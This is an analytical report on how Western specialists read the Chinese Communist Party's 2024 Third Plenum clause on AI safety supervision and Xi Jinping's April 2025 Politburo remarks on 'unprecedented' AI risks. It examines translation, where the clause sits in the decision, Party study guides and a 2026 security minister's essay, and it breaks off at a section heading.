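# How Western analysts read China's 2024 Third Plenum decision and Xi Jinping's 2025 Politburo remarks on AI risk

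## The two documents and why they are disputed

In 2024 and 2025 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party issued two texts that mention the dangers of artificial intelligence. The first is a long decision on economic and social reform, which the Party's Central Committee adopted on 18 July 2024 and published on 21 July (the 2024 decision). In one clause, the committee promises a system for supervising the safety of AI. The second is the official summary of a Politburo meeting on AI held on 25 April 2025 (the 2025 readout). At the meeting Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, told his colleagues that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges".

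Both passages are short and appear in texts that are mostly about other things. Western specialists on Chinese technology policy disagree about what they show. Some think they show that China's top leaders share a worry, common among AI researchers, that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, while others think they show very little. The American debate over whether to slow AI down has since given the disagreement practical importance.

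### How the Party makes a decision and a readout

The Central Committee is the Party's assembly of senior officials, including ministers, provincial leaders and generals. A Party congress elects it every five years. It is too large to govern from week to week. According to Tracking People's Daily's *breaking down the third plenum communique*, 199 full members and 165 alternates attended the July 2024 meeting. Day-to-day power lies with the Politburo, a group of about two dozen Central Committee members, and above all with the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee. Xi leads all three bodies.

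A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee. Each five-year term usually has seven, and by custom the third deals with the economy. The most famous Third Plenum, in 1978, began the market reforms known as "reform and opening up". Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, describes the Third Plenum in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) as a gathering held once every five years that produces a blueprint for economic and social policy. That blueprint is the decision, which the Party's own English translation calls a "resolution". Most outside analysts prefer "decision" because Chinese has a separate word for resolutions.

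Xi described the drafting to the plenum in *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee*. The Politburo set up a drafting group in November 2023, with Xi as its chief and three other senior leaders as deputies. The group first met on 8 December and worked for about seven months. In May 2024 it sent a draft to selected Party members, including retired leaders, and also consulted businesses and scholars. It received 1,911 opinions and suggestions and made 221 revisions. The Standing Committee reviewed drafts three times and the full Politburo twice before the Central Committee saw the text. China's top leaders therefore had several chances to read the AI clause, but it is unclear how much attention they gave it, since the finished text has 60 subsections and some 300 reform measures.

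A plenum decision instructs the rest of the system but has no legal force of its own. The day after the plenum, the Party members who run the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, met to study the text and called it a "programmatic document". *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision*, an analysis by NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, explains that some tasks need new laws, but that for most, the legislature will pass only general provisions or other state bodies will do the work alone. The Central Committee set 2029 as the deadline for all the tasks. It also named seven laws that the legislature should pass or amend. None of them is about AI, which leaves officials a good deal of room to decide what an AI supervision system should look like.

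According to the same analysis, Xi reportedly told the drafters to leave out general measures and measures already under way. If they had followed this instruction strictly, every clause would reveal a new commitment, and none would be boilerplate that officials repeat whatever their views. NPC Observer found that they did not always follow it, at least in the passages on the legislature.

The 2025 text came from a Politburo study session, at which members hear an expert lecture on one subject and Xi gives a closing speech. Under Xi these sessions have taken place roughly every six weeks. According to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, they last about two hours. Party staff choose an expert and work with them on the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities. One professor who lectured in 2013 recalled more than three months of preparation.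 There can be as many as three dress rehearsals, so the participants are unlikely to hear anything the organisers did not plan.

A study session is therefore a fairly good source for the leader's settled views but a poor one for new ideas. ChinaTalk's contributor judges that the sessions firm up and broadcast what the leader thinks, and only sometimes point to future action. One that did was a 2019 session on blockchain, which the industry ministry quoted in a policy document two years later. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, an introduction by CSIS, another Washington think tank, makes the more modest claim that the sessions can signal which issues senior leaders consider important.

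The state news agency Xinhua publishes a readout rather than a transcript. It summarizes who spoke and what Xi "stressed" or "pointed out", mostly in indirect speech. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference of July 2026 that until then Xi's richest speeches on AI had come from such sessions, and outsiders had seen only the summaries. Analysts of the 2025 remarks are therefore working from an official summary and cannot tell what its editors cut.

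### What the 2024 decision contains on AI

AI is a minor subject in the 2024 decision. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, set the Chinese and English texts side by side and counted four mentions.

The first mention comes early, in the part on economic growth, where the Central Committee lists AI among eight "strategic industries", alongside aerospace, new energy and quantum technology, and promises better policies for developing them. Another, in a passage on foreign economic ties, includes AI among the fields in which China wants more platforms for international cooperation.

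The remaining two are about control and appear in separate places. Subsection 40, on governing the internet, has a sentence on generative AI, which produces text and images. The official English version of the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) states that the Party will improve "the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The surrounding sentences are about online public opinion and the protection of minors.

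The clause that started the dispute is in subsection 51, on public security, within the section on national security. In Chinese it is twelve characters long:

> 建立人工智能安全监管制度

The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." In the Chinese, *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", *jianguan* (监管) is the ordinary term for what a regulator does, and *zhidu* (制度) means a standing system or institution, which is more durable than a campaign.

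The clause appears in the same sentence as a promise to strengthen cybersecurity. Earlier parts of the subsection cover disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. The Central Committee did not specify which dangers of AI it had in mind, name a ministry to run the system, or give any date besides the general deadline of 2029.

### What Xinhua reported in April 2025

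The 2025 readout is entirely about AI, so it contains more on the subject than the 2024 decision does. The standard English version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is a translation by Ben Murphy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It has eight paragraphs under a headline with three themes: self-reliance, a strong orientation towards applications, and the orderly development of AI.

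The opening paragraph gives the session's topic, "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. It also gives Xi's main message, which is that China should use the state's power to mobilise national resources, rely on itself, concentrate on applications, and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". The next paragraph names the lecturer, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning. In the third, Xi calls AI a strategic technology that is driving a new industrial transformation. He admits that China has gaps to close, and asks for faster progress in research and industry and better supervision of AI.

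The fourth through sixth paragraphs are about development. In the fourth, Xi said that to win superiority in AI, China must strengthen basic research and master "core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software", so that it has a complete base of hardware and software under its own control. The fifth describes China's advantages, which are plentiful data, a broad industrial system and a huge market. Xi wanted companies to lead innovation and the state to plan computing infrastructure. The sixth lists government support, from tax policy and public procurement to AI education at every stage of schooling.

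The seventh paragraph, which is two sentences long in Murphy's translation, is about risk. The first sentence sets an "unprecedented opportunity for development" against "unprecedented risks and challenges". The second instructs officials to grasp the trends and laws of AI's development and to speed up work on laws and regulations, a system of policies, specifications for applications, and ethical criteria. They must also build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The stated aim is to ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", a formula Xi had already used in 2018 at the Politburo's only earlier session on AI.

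In the eighth and last paragraph, Xi called AI a potential "international public good", offered to help developing countries build up their technology, and urged all parties to form global governance frameworks and standards soon.

The readout contains no concrete example of a risk. In Xinhua's account, Xi did not mention any type of AI system, or any accident or attack that the monitoring should catch, so readers have to infer what was "unprecedented."

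### The three readings

Much of the dispute is over whether Xi and his colleagues had catastrophic AI risk in mind. This is the danger that AI causes death or disruption on a vast scale, either through misuse, such as someone using it to make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The definition leaves out many harms that also worry governments, such as censored or false content, breaches of privacy, biased decisions and lost jobs, so a leader can be very anxious about those harms but indifferent to catastrophe. The idea is contested in the West too. Sheehan points out that scientists disagree about how likely such outcomes are, and that some people in policy circles regard them as a speculative distraction from harms that AI already causes.

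On the endorsement reading, the two texts show that top leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) states this most boldly, calling the plenum Xi's "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". Doomers are people who believe that unchecked AI threatens humanity's survival. After the 2025 session, Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, called the phrase about unprecedented risks Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's message to the Politburo.

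Analysts who lean toward the development-first reading think the two texts rank growth and self-reliance above safety and that their safety lines reveal little. They start from the bulk of the text. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the same forum, saw the 2025 session mainly as a response to American technology controls. Sinocism, a widely read newsletter on Chinese politics, led with the "bad news for Nvidia", the American chipmaker that stood to lose sales. Helen Toner of CSET thought the readout was most notable for how closely it matched the Party's earlier statements on AI.

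Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, took a middle position. They agreed that the 2025 language was stronger than before and unusually detailed, but concluded in DigiChina's forum that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach to AI safety.

Most of these writers qualify their readings. Sheehan thought the plenum clause potentially significant, but in the same article he called the evidence mixed and judged China's leaders to be at least as worried about falling behind the United States as about AI risk. ChinaTalk's contributor found the new language on risk "most striking" but noted that nothing substantial had yet come of the 2024 clause. Analysts examine single paragraphs this closely partly because statements on AI from Xi himself were rare in 2025.

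### Why the reading matters outside China

The dispute matters beyond specialists because an argument about American policy depends on it. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described the version he kept hearing, which is that America must slow down AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but cannot do so because China won't slow down too.

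Politicians have made shorter versions of the argument. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that if the United States paused over safety it might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", a remark that opens The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown that month, but only as far as American firms' lead over China allows, according to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* by Zhuang (2026), written with Matt Sheehan.

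The claim that China won't slow down is about what a few people in Beijing believe and want. Thompson noticed that people in the AI industry often made this claim just after admitting that they were no experts on China. The 2024 decision and the 2025 readout are among the few places where those leaders have put their views on record. The endorsement reading implies that China's leaders have their own reason to want limits on the most dangerous systems, while the development-first reading implies that they would see an American pause mainly as a chance to catch up.

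Leaders' beliefs about AI risk only loosely determine their policies, though. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Leaders in that position might dread losing control of AI and race anyway, because they expect the other side to cheat. A government might also restrain its AI companies while giving hardly any thought to catastrophe, if it has other reasons to control them tightly.

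Two camps in the American debate care about the answer. China hawks hold that the United States must stay ahead in AI and should deny China the means to catch up, chiefly advanced chips. Many of them are not worried about AI itself, but some are. Amodei, for example, called in his essay for both a slowdown and tighter export controls, and warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). Advocates of cooperation think that the two governments can and should agree on at least some limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as evidence that China wants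 to coordinate. Singer (2026) backed the decision to put AI on the agenda when President Trump met Xi in Beijing that May. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, argues that talk of a race has damaged the prospects of such cooperation.

The camps match the readings only roughly, with hawks favoring development-first and cooperators favoring endorsement. A hawk can accept that Xi fears loss of control and still doubt that China would keep an agreement. Sheehan, who believes that concern in Beijing has grown, also considers any binding international agreement on the most advanced AI very unlikely.

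## What "AI safety" meant in the 2024 decision

The endorsement reading holds only if the Central Committee used *anquan* roughly as Western AI researchers use "AI safety", to mean protection against disasters that advanced systems might cause. Chinese officials would also use the word for problems such as hacking, spying and political rumours, so the committee may have meant those instead. The clause is too short to show which meaning was intended, so analysts have looked at where it appears in the decision and at what Party bodies later wrote to explain it.

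### *Anquan* and the English versions

English speakers tend to say "safety" when the danger is an accident and "security" when it is an enemy. Sheehan warns that because *anquan* makes no such distinction, it blurs the extreme risks that foreigners discuss under "AI safety" with a much wider set of Chinese concerns, from protecting AI models against hackers to keeping politically sensitive material out of their answers. He writes "safety/security" when the context does not make the meaning clear. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the research group China Media Project says the English terms are also fuzzy around the world, and that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways.

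The translators of the decision had to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, which occurs in nearly every sentence of the Chinese subsection on public security. In the CPC Central Committee's English text, they used "security" in the heading and "safety" for workplaces, food and drugs. They translated the single term 生物安全 as "biosafety and biosecurity", presumably because they thought officials should guard against both laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. For AI they wrote only "safety". They worked for the Party's own Institute of Party History and Literature, which is named on the text's first page, so their choice carries more authority than an outsider's guess. But they were writing for foreigners, who already knew "AI safety" as a respectable phrase, and the officials who carry out the decision work from the Chinese.

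The translators also added a purpose when they wrote "to ensure the safety of" AI. The Chinese is a string of nouns (AI, *anquan*, supervision, system) with no "to ensure" or "of". A reader can take it to mean keeping people safe from AI, protecting AI systems from attackers, or dealing with security problems that people cause by using AI. Sheehan's literal version, "AI safety supervision and regulation system", which China Media Project also uses, keeps the string of nouns, although he too had to pick an English word for *anquan*. His "supervision and regulation" also translates *jianguan* better than "oversight" does, because a Chinese agency that does *jianguan* over banks or medicines writes rules and punishes those who break them.

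*100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a translation published by CSIS of a Party study guide to the decision, renders *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". One question's heading refers to "a regulatory system for AI safety", but the first line of the answer translates the same Chinese phrase as "AI security regulatory system". Further down, Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit becomes the "AI Security Summit". That summit was about extreme risks from the most advanced models, and the Chinese compilers referred to it with the same word, *anquan*, that appears in the plenum clause. The word can therefore have the meaning that the endorsement reading requires, but it is harder to establish whether the Central Committee used it that way in July 2024.

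### What the clause could cover

One possible meaning is political and content security, which means stopping AI from producing or spreading material that the Party sees as a threat to its rule. Chinese AI regulation up to 2024 was mostly about this. The first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required "safety/security evaluations" (again *anquan* in Chinese) from companies. Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights. The Economist described regulators marking algorithms on their compliance with socialist values and on whether they might "subvert state power". An official who had spent two years applying such rules could easily have read the plenum clause as an order for more regulation of this kind.

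The clause could also refer to large threats to public safety, meaning accidents or attacks that endanger people's lives and health. An AI system might bring down a power grid, for example, or help someone make a pathogen. This reading covers the misuse half of catastrophic AI risk, but also many events that are serious without being catastrophic.

Finally, the Central Committee may have had loss of control in mind. In 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi repeated the call in October 2023 in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for other governments. The drafters of the plenum decision almost certainly knew the phrase, since Xi had used it only nine months earlier, but they left it out. The omission is weak evidence that they didn't mean loss of control, because they gave no details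 on the neighbouring subject of cybersecurity either. Still, nothing in the wording points specifically to loss of control, so reading the decision that way requires assuming that the drafters took it for granted as part of AI safety.

The Central Committee could have wanted one system to do all of this, so the analysts are asking which dangers most concerned the drafters.

### Sheehan's argument from placement

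Sheehan offered the most careful answer, in an article of 27 August 2024. Party drafters sort a decision's hundreds of measures by subject, so he argued that the clauses around an obscure one are a clue to its meaning.

The AI clause ends the subsection on public security, after disaster relief, workplace accidents, food, drugs and biological hazards. Sheehan infers from this placement that the committee was thinking of large-scale threats to the public, "akin to natural and industrial disasters or public health threats". He also notes that the committee dealt with generative AI, and so with the content it produces, in a separate part of the decision, and concludes "with confidence" that AI safety in the public security clause does not refer to content.

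In an interview published by China Media Project, a specialist on Chinese AI policy also read the clause as being about public safety rather than content, and called it the first direct reference to AI safety in such a high-level document.

The three other subsections on national security in the CPC Central Committee's text give Sheehan some further support, because AI appears in none of them. The first covers the national security system as a whole, including early warning of risks and the protection of key sectors. The second covers social governance, including public complaints, organised crime and law and order, and the third covers dangers from abroad, including foreign sanctions and interference. If the drafters had been worried chiefly about unrest or foreign subversion, these subsections would have been more natural places for the AI clause than a paragraph on floods, factories and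 medicines.

So the placement makes it unlikely that content was the main concern, but it is weaker evidence of how large a danger the committee foresaw. Floods and epidemics can kill thousands of people, but food and drug regulators spend most of their time on contaminated or mislabelled products, and workplace inspectors may investigate a fire at a single factory. Sheehan's phrase "large-scale" fits the floods and epidemics much better than the rest. If the drafters thought of AI as something like a medicine, they may have wanted a regulator for faulty driving software and unreliable diagnostic tools.

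The decision's reference to cybersecurity also complicates Sheehan's conclusion. It appears in the same sentence as AI, and Sheehan says only that the cybersecurity provision is vague. The Cyberspace Administration of China handles both cybersecurity and online content. A cybersecurity standards committee under that agency made the first attempt to explain the AI clause in detail, in a September 2024 framework with a long list of AI risks, from leaked state secrets to machines that compete with humans for control. The drafters may have separated content from safety on paper, but the officials who turned the clause into policy had no strong reason to keep them apart.

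The Central Committee opened the national security part of the decision by calling for a "holistic approach to national security", Xi's doctrine that nearly every field of policy has a security side. The study guide published by CSIS lists sixteen fields that the doctrine covers, from politics and the military to the polar regions and biology. AI is not on that list, but two questions later the guide calls AI security an important part of the doctrine. Under such a broad heading, a clause about public safety can take on a political meaning without any change to its wording.

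The clause's placement is almost no evidence of whether its drafters feared loss of control. An AI system that escaped its operators might well cause a public disaster, so a drafter who feared this would probably have put the clause where it is. A drafter worried only about AI-assisted hacking of hospitals would have put it there too. Sheehan wrote that the exact risks the Party had in mind remained unclear, and he expected to learn more from what the government did next.

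### How the Party explained the clause

After a plenum, Party organs publish material to teach officials what the decision means. The most useful text on the AI clause is the study guide, a book of a hundred questions and answers compiled by teams at two publishing houses. Study Press belongs to the Party's Propaganda Department, and the Party Building Books Publishing Press belongs to its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Question 97 is why China needs a system for supervising AI safety.

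The text first praises AI as a strategic technology that pulls other industries along, like the lead goose in a formation. It then cites Xi's instructions to assess and prevent AI's potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". Finally, it gives three reasons for the new system.

The compilers begin with the speed of AI's development. They write that large models and generative AI have made a breakthrough, and that AI may alter employment, strain the law and social ethics, invade privacy and "challenge the norms of international relations". They add that it will affect government, economic security, social stability and even global governance. The State Council, China's cabinet, had published almost the same sentence about these risks in its AI development plan of July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT.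 The compilers seem to have copied a standard list, so it is poor evidence of any new fears in Beijing since then.

The compilers ask more of officials in their next reason, the quality of economic growth. They say China must learn from the many historical cases of "development first, governance later". Officials should recognise that a disruptive technology may bring unpredictable security risks, and should give up growth "at the expense of safety". They should examine each "disruptive innovation" for "loopholes or blind spots" and deal with them promptly. This amounts to an instruction to regulate before anyone has shown that a product does harm, and an official who took it seriously would have grounds to hold back a new model. But the same paragraph also calls AI an important engine of growth, and its rule is "development and governance at the same time", which does not go as far as slowing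 down.

The last reason is that China should take part in and lead the global governance of AI. The compilers write that AI is "tied to the destiny of all mankind". They note that the United States has set AI standards, the European Union has written regulations and Britain has held its summit. They end by complaining about *xiaoyuan gaoqiang*, or "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's name for its controls on technology exports. The CSIS translators render the phrase as "walled gardens".

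The line about mankind has an older source, though it sounds like something a person worried about human extinction would write. Xi's 2023 initiative begins with nearly the same words, except that the subject is the governance of AI. In the official translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), governance "bears on the future of humanity". The verb in the Chinese version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), is *youguan* (攸关), which means that a thing matters greatly to an outcome, without implying that the outcome will be bad. By 2024 this was a stock phrase from Chinese diplomacy, and the compilers used it in a passage about diplomacy.

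The borrowing slightly supports the endorsement reading. The study guide, published by two Party presses, gave Chinese officials the same language on AI safety that Beijing uses with foreigners, and few foreigners would read it. This is some evidence against the common suspicion that Beijing speaks of AI safety only to foreigners, to win a seat at international meetings.

Two Western accounts seem to describe different documents but were almost certainly quoting different parts of the same text. In late August 2024, The Economist quoted a study guide for officials with the line about mankind. Two days later, Sheehan described an "official explainer" that named employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not refer explicitly to the frontier risks that Westerners discuss. Both descriptions fit the answer to question 97, where that list and the line about mankind are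 two paragraphs apart.

Sheehan found a clearer reference to advanced AI in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Central Committee. An opinion article published there after the plenum stressed the potential dangers of large models. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for technology to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", in Sheehan's translation. The word "controllability" is weak evidence by itself because, as Sheehan points out, when senior leaders spoke of controllable AI in earlier years, the context suggested national control over the technology, without reliance on foreign suppliers. But the article's call to make general-purpose models controllable through safety research is closer to what Western researchers work on.

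How much weight the article deserves depends on who wrote it, and Sheehan does not name the writer. People's Daily prints both editorials that senior propaganda officials clear line by line and signed pieces by scholars arguing for their own field. A scholar's piece would show that the subject was acceptable in the Party's main newspaper, but not that the drafters of the clause had large models in mind.

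According to The Economist, Xi "is said to have personally edited" the study guide. If he did, question 97 would be close to a statement of his own views. The magazine gave no source for this, and the publication details do not support it. CSIS names the two presses as compilers and does not mention Xi as an editor. The guide also refers to Xi in the third person, saying that he "attaches great importance" to AI. Xi did lead the group that drafted the decision, as he told the plenum, and someone may have confused the decision with the guide. It is safer to assume that the guide gives the Party's approved explanation, written by staff who knew which of Xi's phrases to use.

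### Where The Economist went beyond the text

The Economist's article has done more than any other to spread the idea that Xi shares the fears of AI doomers. Doomers fear for humanity's survival, so the magazine's claim that Xi takes their concerns seriously is a claim about extinction. The article cites the plenum clause and the study guide as evidence. Where its wording can be compared with the originals, it is usually stronger or narrower.

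| The Economist | The originals |
|---|---|
| AI risks appear alongside biohazards and natural disasters | They also appear alongside workplace accidents, food, drugs and cybersecurity |
| The plenum called for "monitoring AI safety" | The Chinese is *jianguan*, which includes writing and enforcing rules |
| This was "a reference to the technology's potential to endanger humans" | The Central Committee did not name any danger |
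| China should abandon "uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety | The compilers wrote *cufang* growth, meaning crude or wasteful growth |
| AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" | The compilers wrote that AI bears on it |

The most important explanation is that the clause refers to AI's potential to endanger humans. The Economist presented this as the plain meaning of the words, but it is an inference, and the article does not give the reasoning behind it. Sheehan's argument about the clause's placement would supply some of that reasoning, but it supports only a reference to danger to the public, which is much less than danger to the human species.

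Translating *cufang* (粗放) as "uninhibited" also changes the tone. Chinese economists use the term for growth that comes from adding more labour, land and capital, not from using them more efficiently, as when heavy industry polluted China's rivers. The CSIS translators chose "extensive", the standard technical term, though few readers outside economics will recognise it. The compilers were telling officials to avoid careless expansion, but "uninhibited growth" makes it sound as if they wanted to restrain AI itself.

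The Economist reported that the Party wanted regulation to be pre-emptive rather than reactive. On this point it followed the guide closely, since the guide calls for "forward-looking prevention".

The article as a whole is also more cautious than the sentence people quote from it. Its headline is a question. The writer describes an elite split over AI, with ministries pursuing different aims, and reports that most of China's security officials consider falling behind America the bigger risk. Apart from the two texts, the evidence about Xi's own thinking is a letter he sent in June 2024 praising the work of Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has warned of extinction. The article ends with the debate between doomers and their opponents far from settled. "Clearest signal yet" may even be fair, given how faint the earlier signals were, but the texts don't show that Xi had come to fear extinction.

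### What the security minister listed in 2026

A much fuller official account of AI's dangers appeared on 13 September 2026, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in *China Cyberspace*, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. His ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. Cowhig (2026), who translated the essay's opening in *2026*, renders the essay's title as a call to "build a strong security barrier" for AI and to promote its "sound and orderly development".

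The essay belongs to the same line of policy as the 2024 clause. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reported that Chen was writing about how to carry out the part of the new five-year plan on modernising the "national security system and capacity". The AI clause in the 2024 decision appears under a heading with those same words. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen also called for quickly creating a full system to prevent and control AI risks. The word for the risks is *anquan*, as before.

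Chen sorted the risks into six groups, as reported by the financial news site 金融界 in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). He put political security first. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and that hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and large numbers of automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He called this public-opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.

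Chen's second group of risks is cyberattacks. He wrote that two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, marked the start of a period in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and attacks run without human involvement. He saw this as a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure. His third group is spying and leaks. He wrote that foreign intelligence services use AI to gather secrets and that careless Chinese users type sensitive data into foreign products. He also mentioned open-source AI agents, nicknamed "lobsters", that became a craze in China in early 2026 and could let outsiders take over a user's device.

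The fourth risk is that China will have too little AI. Chen complained that countries with a lead in AI use blacklists, export controls and closed technical standards to keep others from catching up. Western researchers would not call this an AI safety problem, but the term *anquan* includes it. The fifth group covers social strain from biased and opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. The last is military, and Chen's example is the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he thought AI was moving from a supporting role to a leading one.

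Loss of control is not one of the six groups. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Chen did not mention human extinction either, although American AI executives had spent the previous week talking about it. The group on cyberattacks comes closest to catastrophic risk, because an attack on power or water supplies could kill many people.

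Chen's essay makes it harder to translate *anquan* simply as "safety". When the minister most concerned with national security wrote about AI *anquan* at length, he began with the subject that Sheehan had excluded from the 2024 clause. Sheehan may still have read the clause correctly. Chen was writing two years later, after AI systems had become far better at hacking and at imitating people, and his priorities reflect his job as head of a service whose main duty is to protect the Party from its enemies. But the essay does show how easily officials can fill a system for AI *anquan* with political work, whatever the drafters intended in 2024.

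Chen's ranking also does not reliably show Xi's priorities. Chen, China's security minister, left loss of control off his list of six dangers. Two months earlier, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi had called for better measures against loss of control and had said that AI must stay under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026).

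## How much was new in Xi's words of April 2025

Xi had talked about the risks of AI before, so the case for reading the 2025 readout as an endorsement depends mostly on what was new in it. This time he also called the risks "unprecedented" and asked officials to build systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Analysts who favor the endorsement reading argue that if his staff chose those words with care, he had probably become more worried.

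### From a changed phrase to a changed mind

Party writers reuse fixed phrases for years, so outside analysts watch for changes in them. After the 2024 plenum, for example, China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) treated the decision as clear proof that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", although only one short clause of the decision is about AI safety.

Such an inference holds only if the drafters chose the words deliberately, the words are new, and a change in the leaders' thinking is the most likely reason for choosing them.

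The wording of a Politburo study session is probably deliberate, since the sessions take months to prepare. The phrases are also reused for years, so a new one stands out. In October 2018, at the Politburo's earlier session on AI, Xi compared AI to a lead goose and told officials to analyse and prevent its "potential risks". Both the comparison and the instruction reappeared almost six years later in the Party's study guide to the 2024 decision.

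Showing that Xi's words were new is harder, because it requires searching everything that Chinese leaders and ministries have published on AI, including texts written for foreigners. Inferring new thinking from new words is the weakest step, because drafters may also change a phrase to reflect changes in the technology, suit a different audience, or balance a sentence.

ChinaTalk's contributor compared the 2018 and 2025 readouts and found that much of the language had changed, often by becoming more specific. In 2018 Xi asked for AI development to follow "demand" and be "problem-oriented". By 2025 a similar idea, the orientation towards applications, had moved up into the headline and opening summary. An analyst who takes the word "unprecedented" as evidence of greater fear should also take the new headline as evidence of greater eagerness to put AI to use, especially since the headline is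 more prominent than "unprecedented", which appears in the seventh paragraph.

A later session offers a rough check on whether Xi's staff write about risk this way for every new technology. On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries", a group that includes robots guided by AI. According to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, Xi told officials to balance development and security and to "guard against related risks". The only danger he described was commercial, in that such industries take a long time to mature and carry "high market risks". He did not call any risk unprecedented or ask for emergency systems. One comparison is weak evidence, especially with so mixed a group of industries, but it suggests that the drafters in 2025 chose their risk language for AI in particular.

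### The wording from 2018 to 2025

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured at the 2018 session on 31 October, a little over a year after the State Council published its AI development plan. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the Xinhua readout, Xi calls developing AI faster an "important strategic handhold" in global technological competition. He discusses risk only near the end, in a long paragraph about using AI in schools, hospitals, housing, government services and public security.

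The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which was addressed to other governments, and the 2024 decision came between the two sessions. The table compares the English versions of all four.

| Text | Description of the risks | Aim | What to build or strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 readout | "potential risks" | "secure, reliable, and controllable" | Risk analysis, laws, institutions, ethical principles |
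| 2023 initiative | "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" | "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", and "always" under human control | Testing by level of risk, laws, ethical review |
| 2024 decision | None | "safety" | "oversight systems" |
| 2025 readout | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | Laws, ethical criteria, monitoring, early warning, emergency response |

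In 2018 Xi spoke of AI's risks as a matter for officials to study in advance. By 2023 he was describing them as risks that AI already brings, as he did again in 2025. The change in tone therefore came well before the April session, in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

The language did not grow steadily stronger, either. The Chinese foreign ministry's English text of the 2023 initiative is much more specific about dangers than the 2025 readout. In it, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, warns of misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, urges caution with military AI, and asks developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict. It also contains the line about human control. In 2025 Xi named none of these dangers and, at least in Xinhua's summary, did not mention human control.

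The difference in audience partly makes up for this, because general language about risk means more when it comes with an order to subordinates. In 2023 Beijing was appealing to foreign governments, which could ignore it, whereas in 2025 Xi was instructing the people who run China, and Xinhua relayed his instructions to other officials.

The topic of the Politburo's study session also changed, from the "current status and trends" of AI development in 2018 to strengthening AI's "development and supervision" in 2025. The word for supervision, *jianguan*, is the one used in the 2024 clause. The organisers had to settle the topic before they could prepare a lecture on it, so the choice is less likely to be merely rhetorical than an adjective in Xi's closing speech. But China had hardly any rules on AI in 2018 and several by 2025, so the new topic may simply reflect work that the government was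 already doing.

### "Unprecedented risks and challenges"

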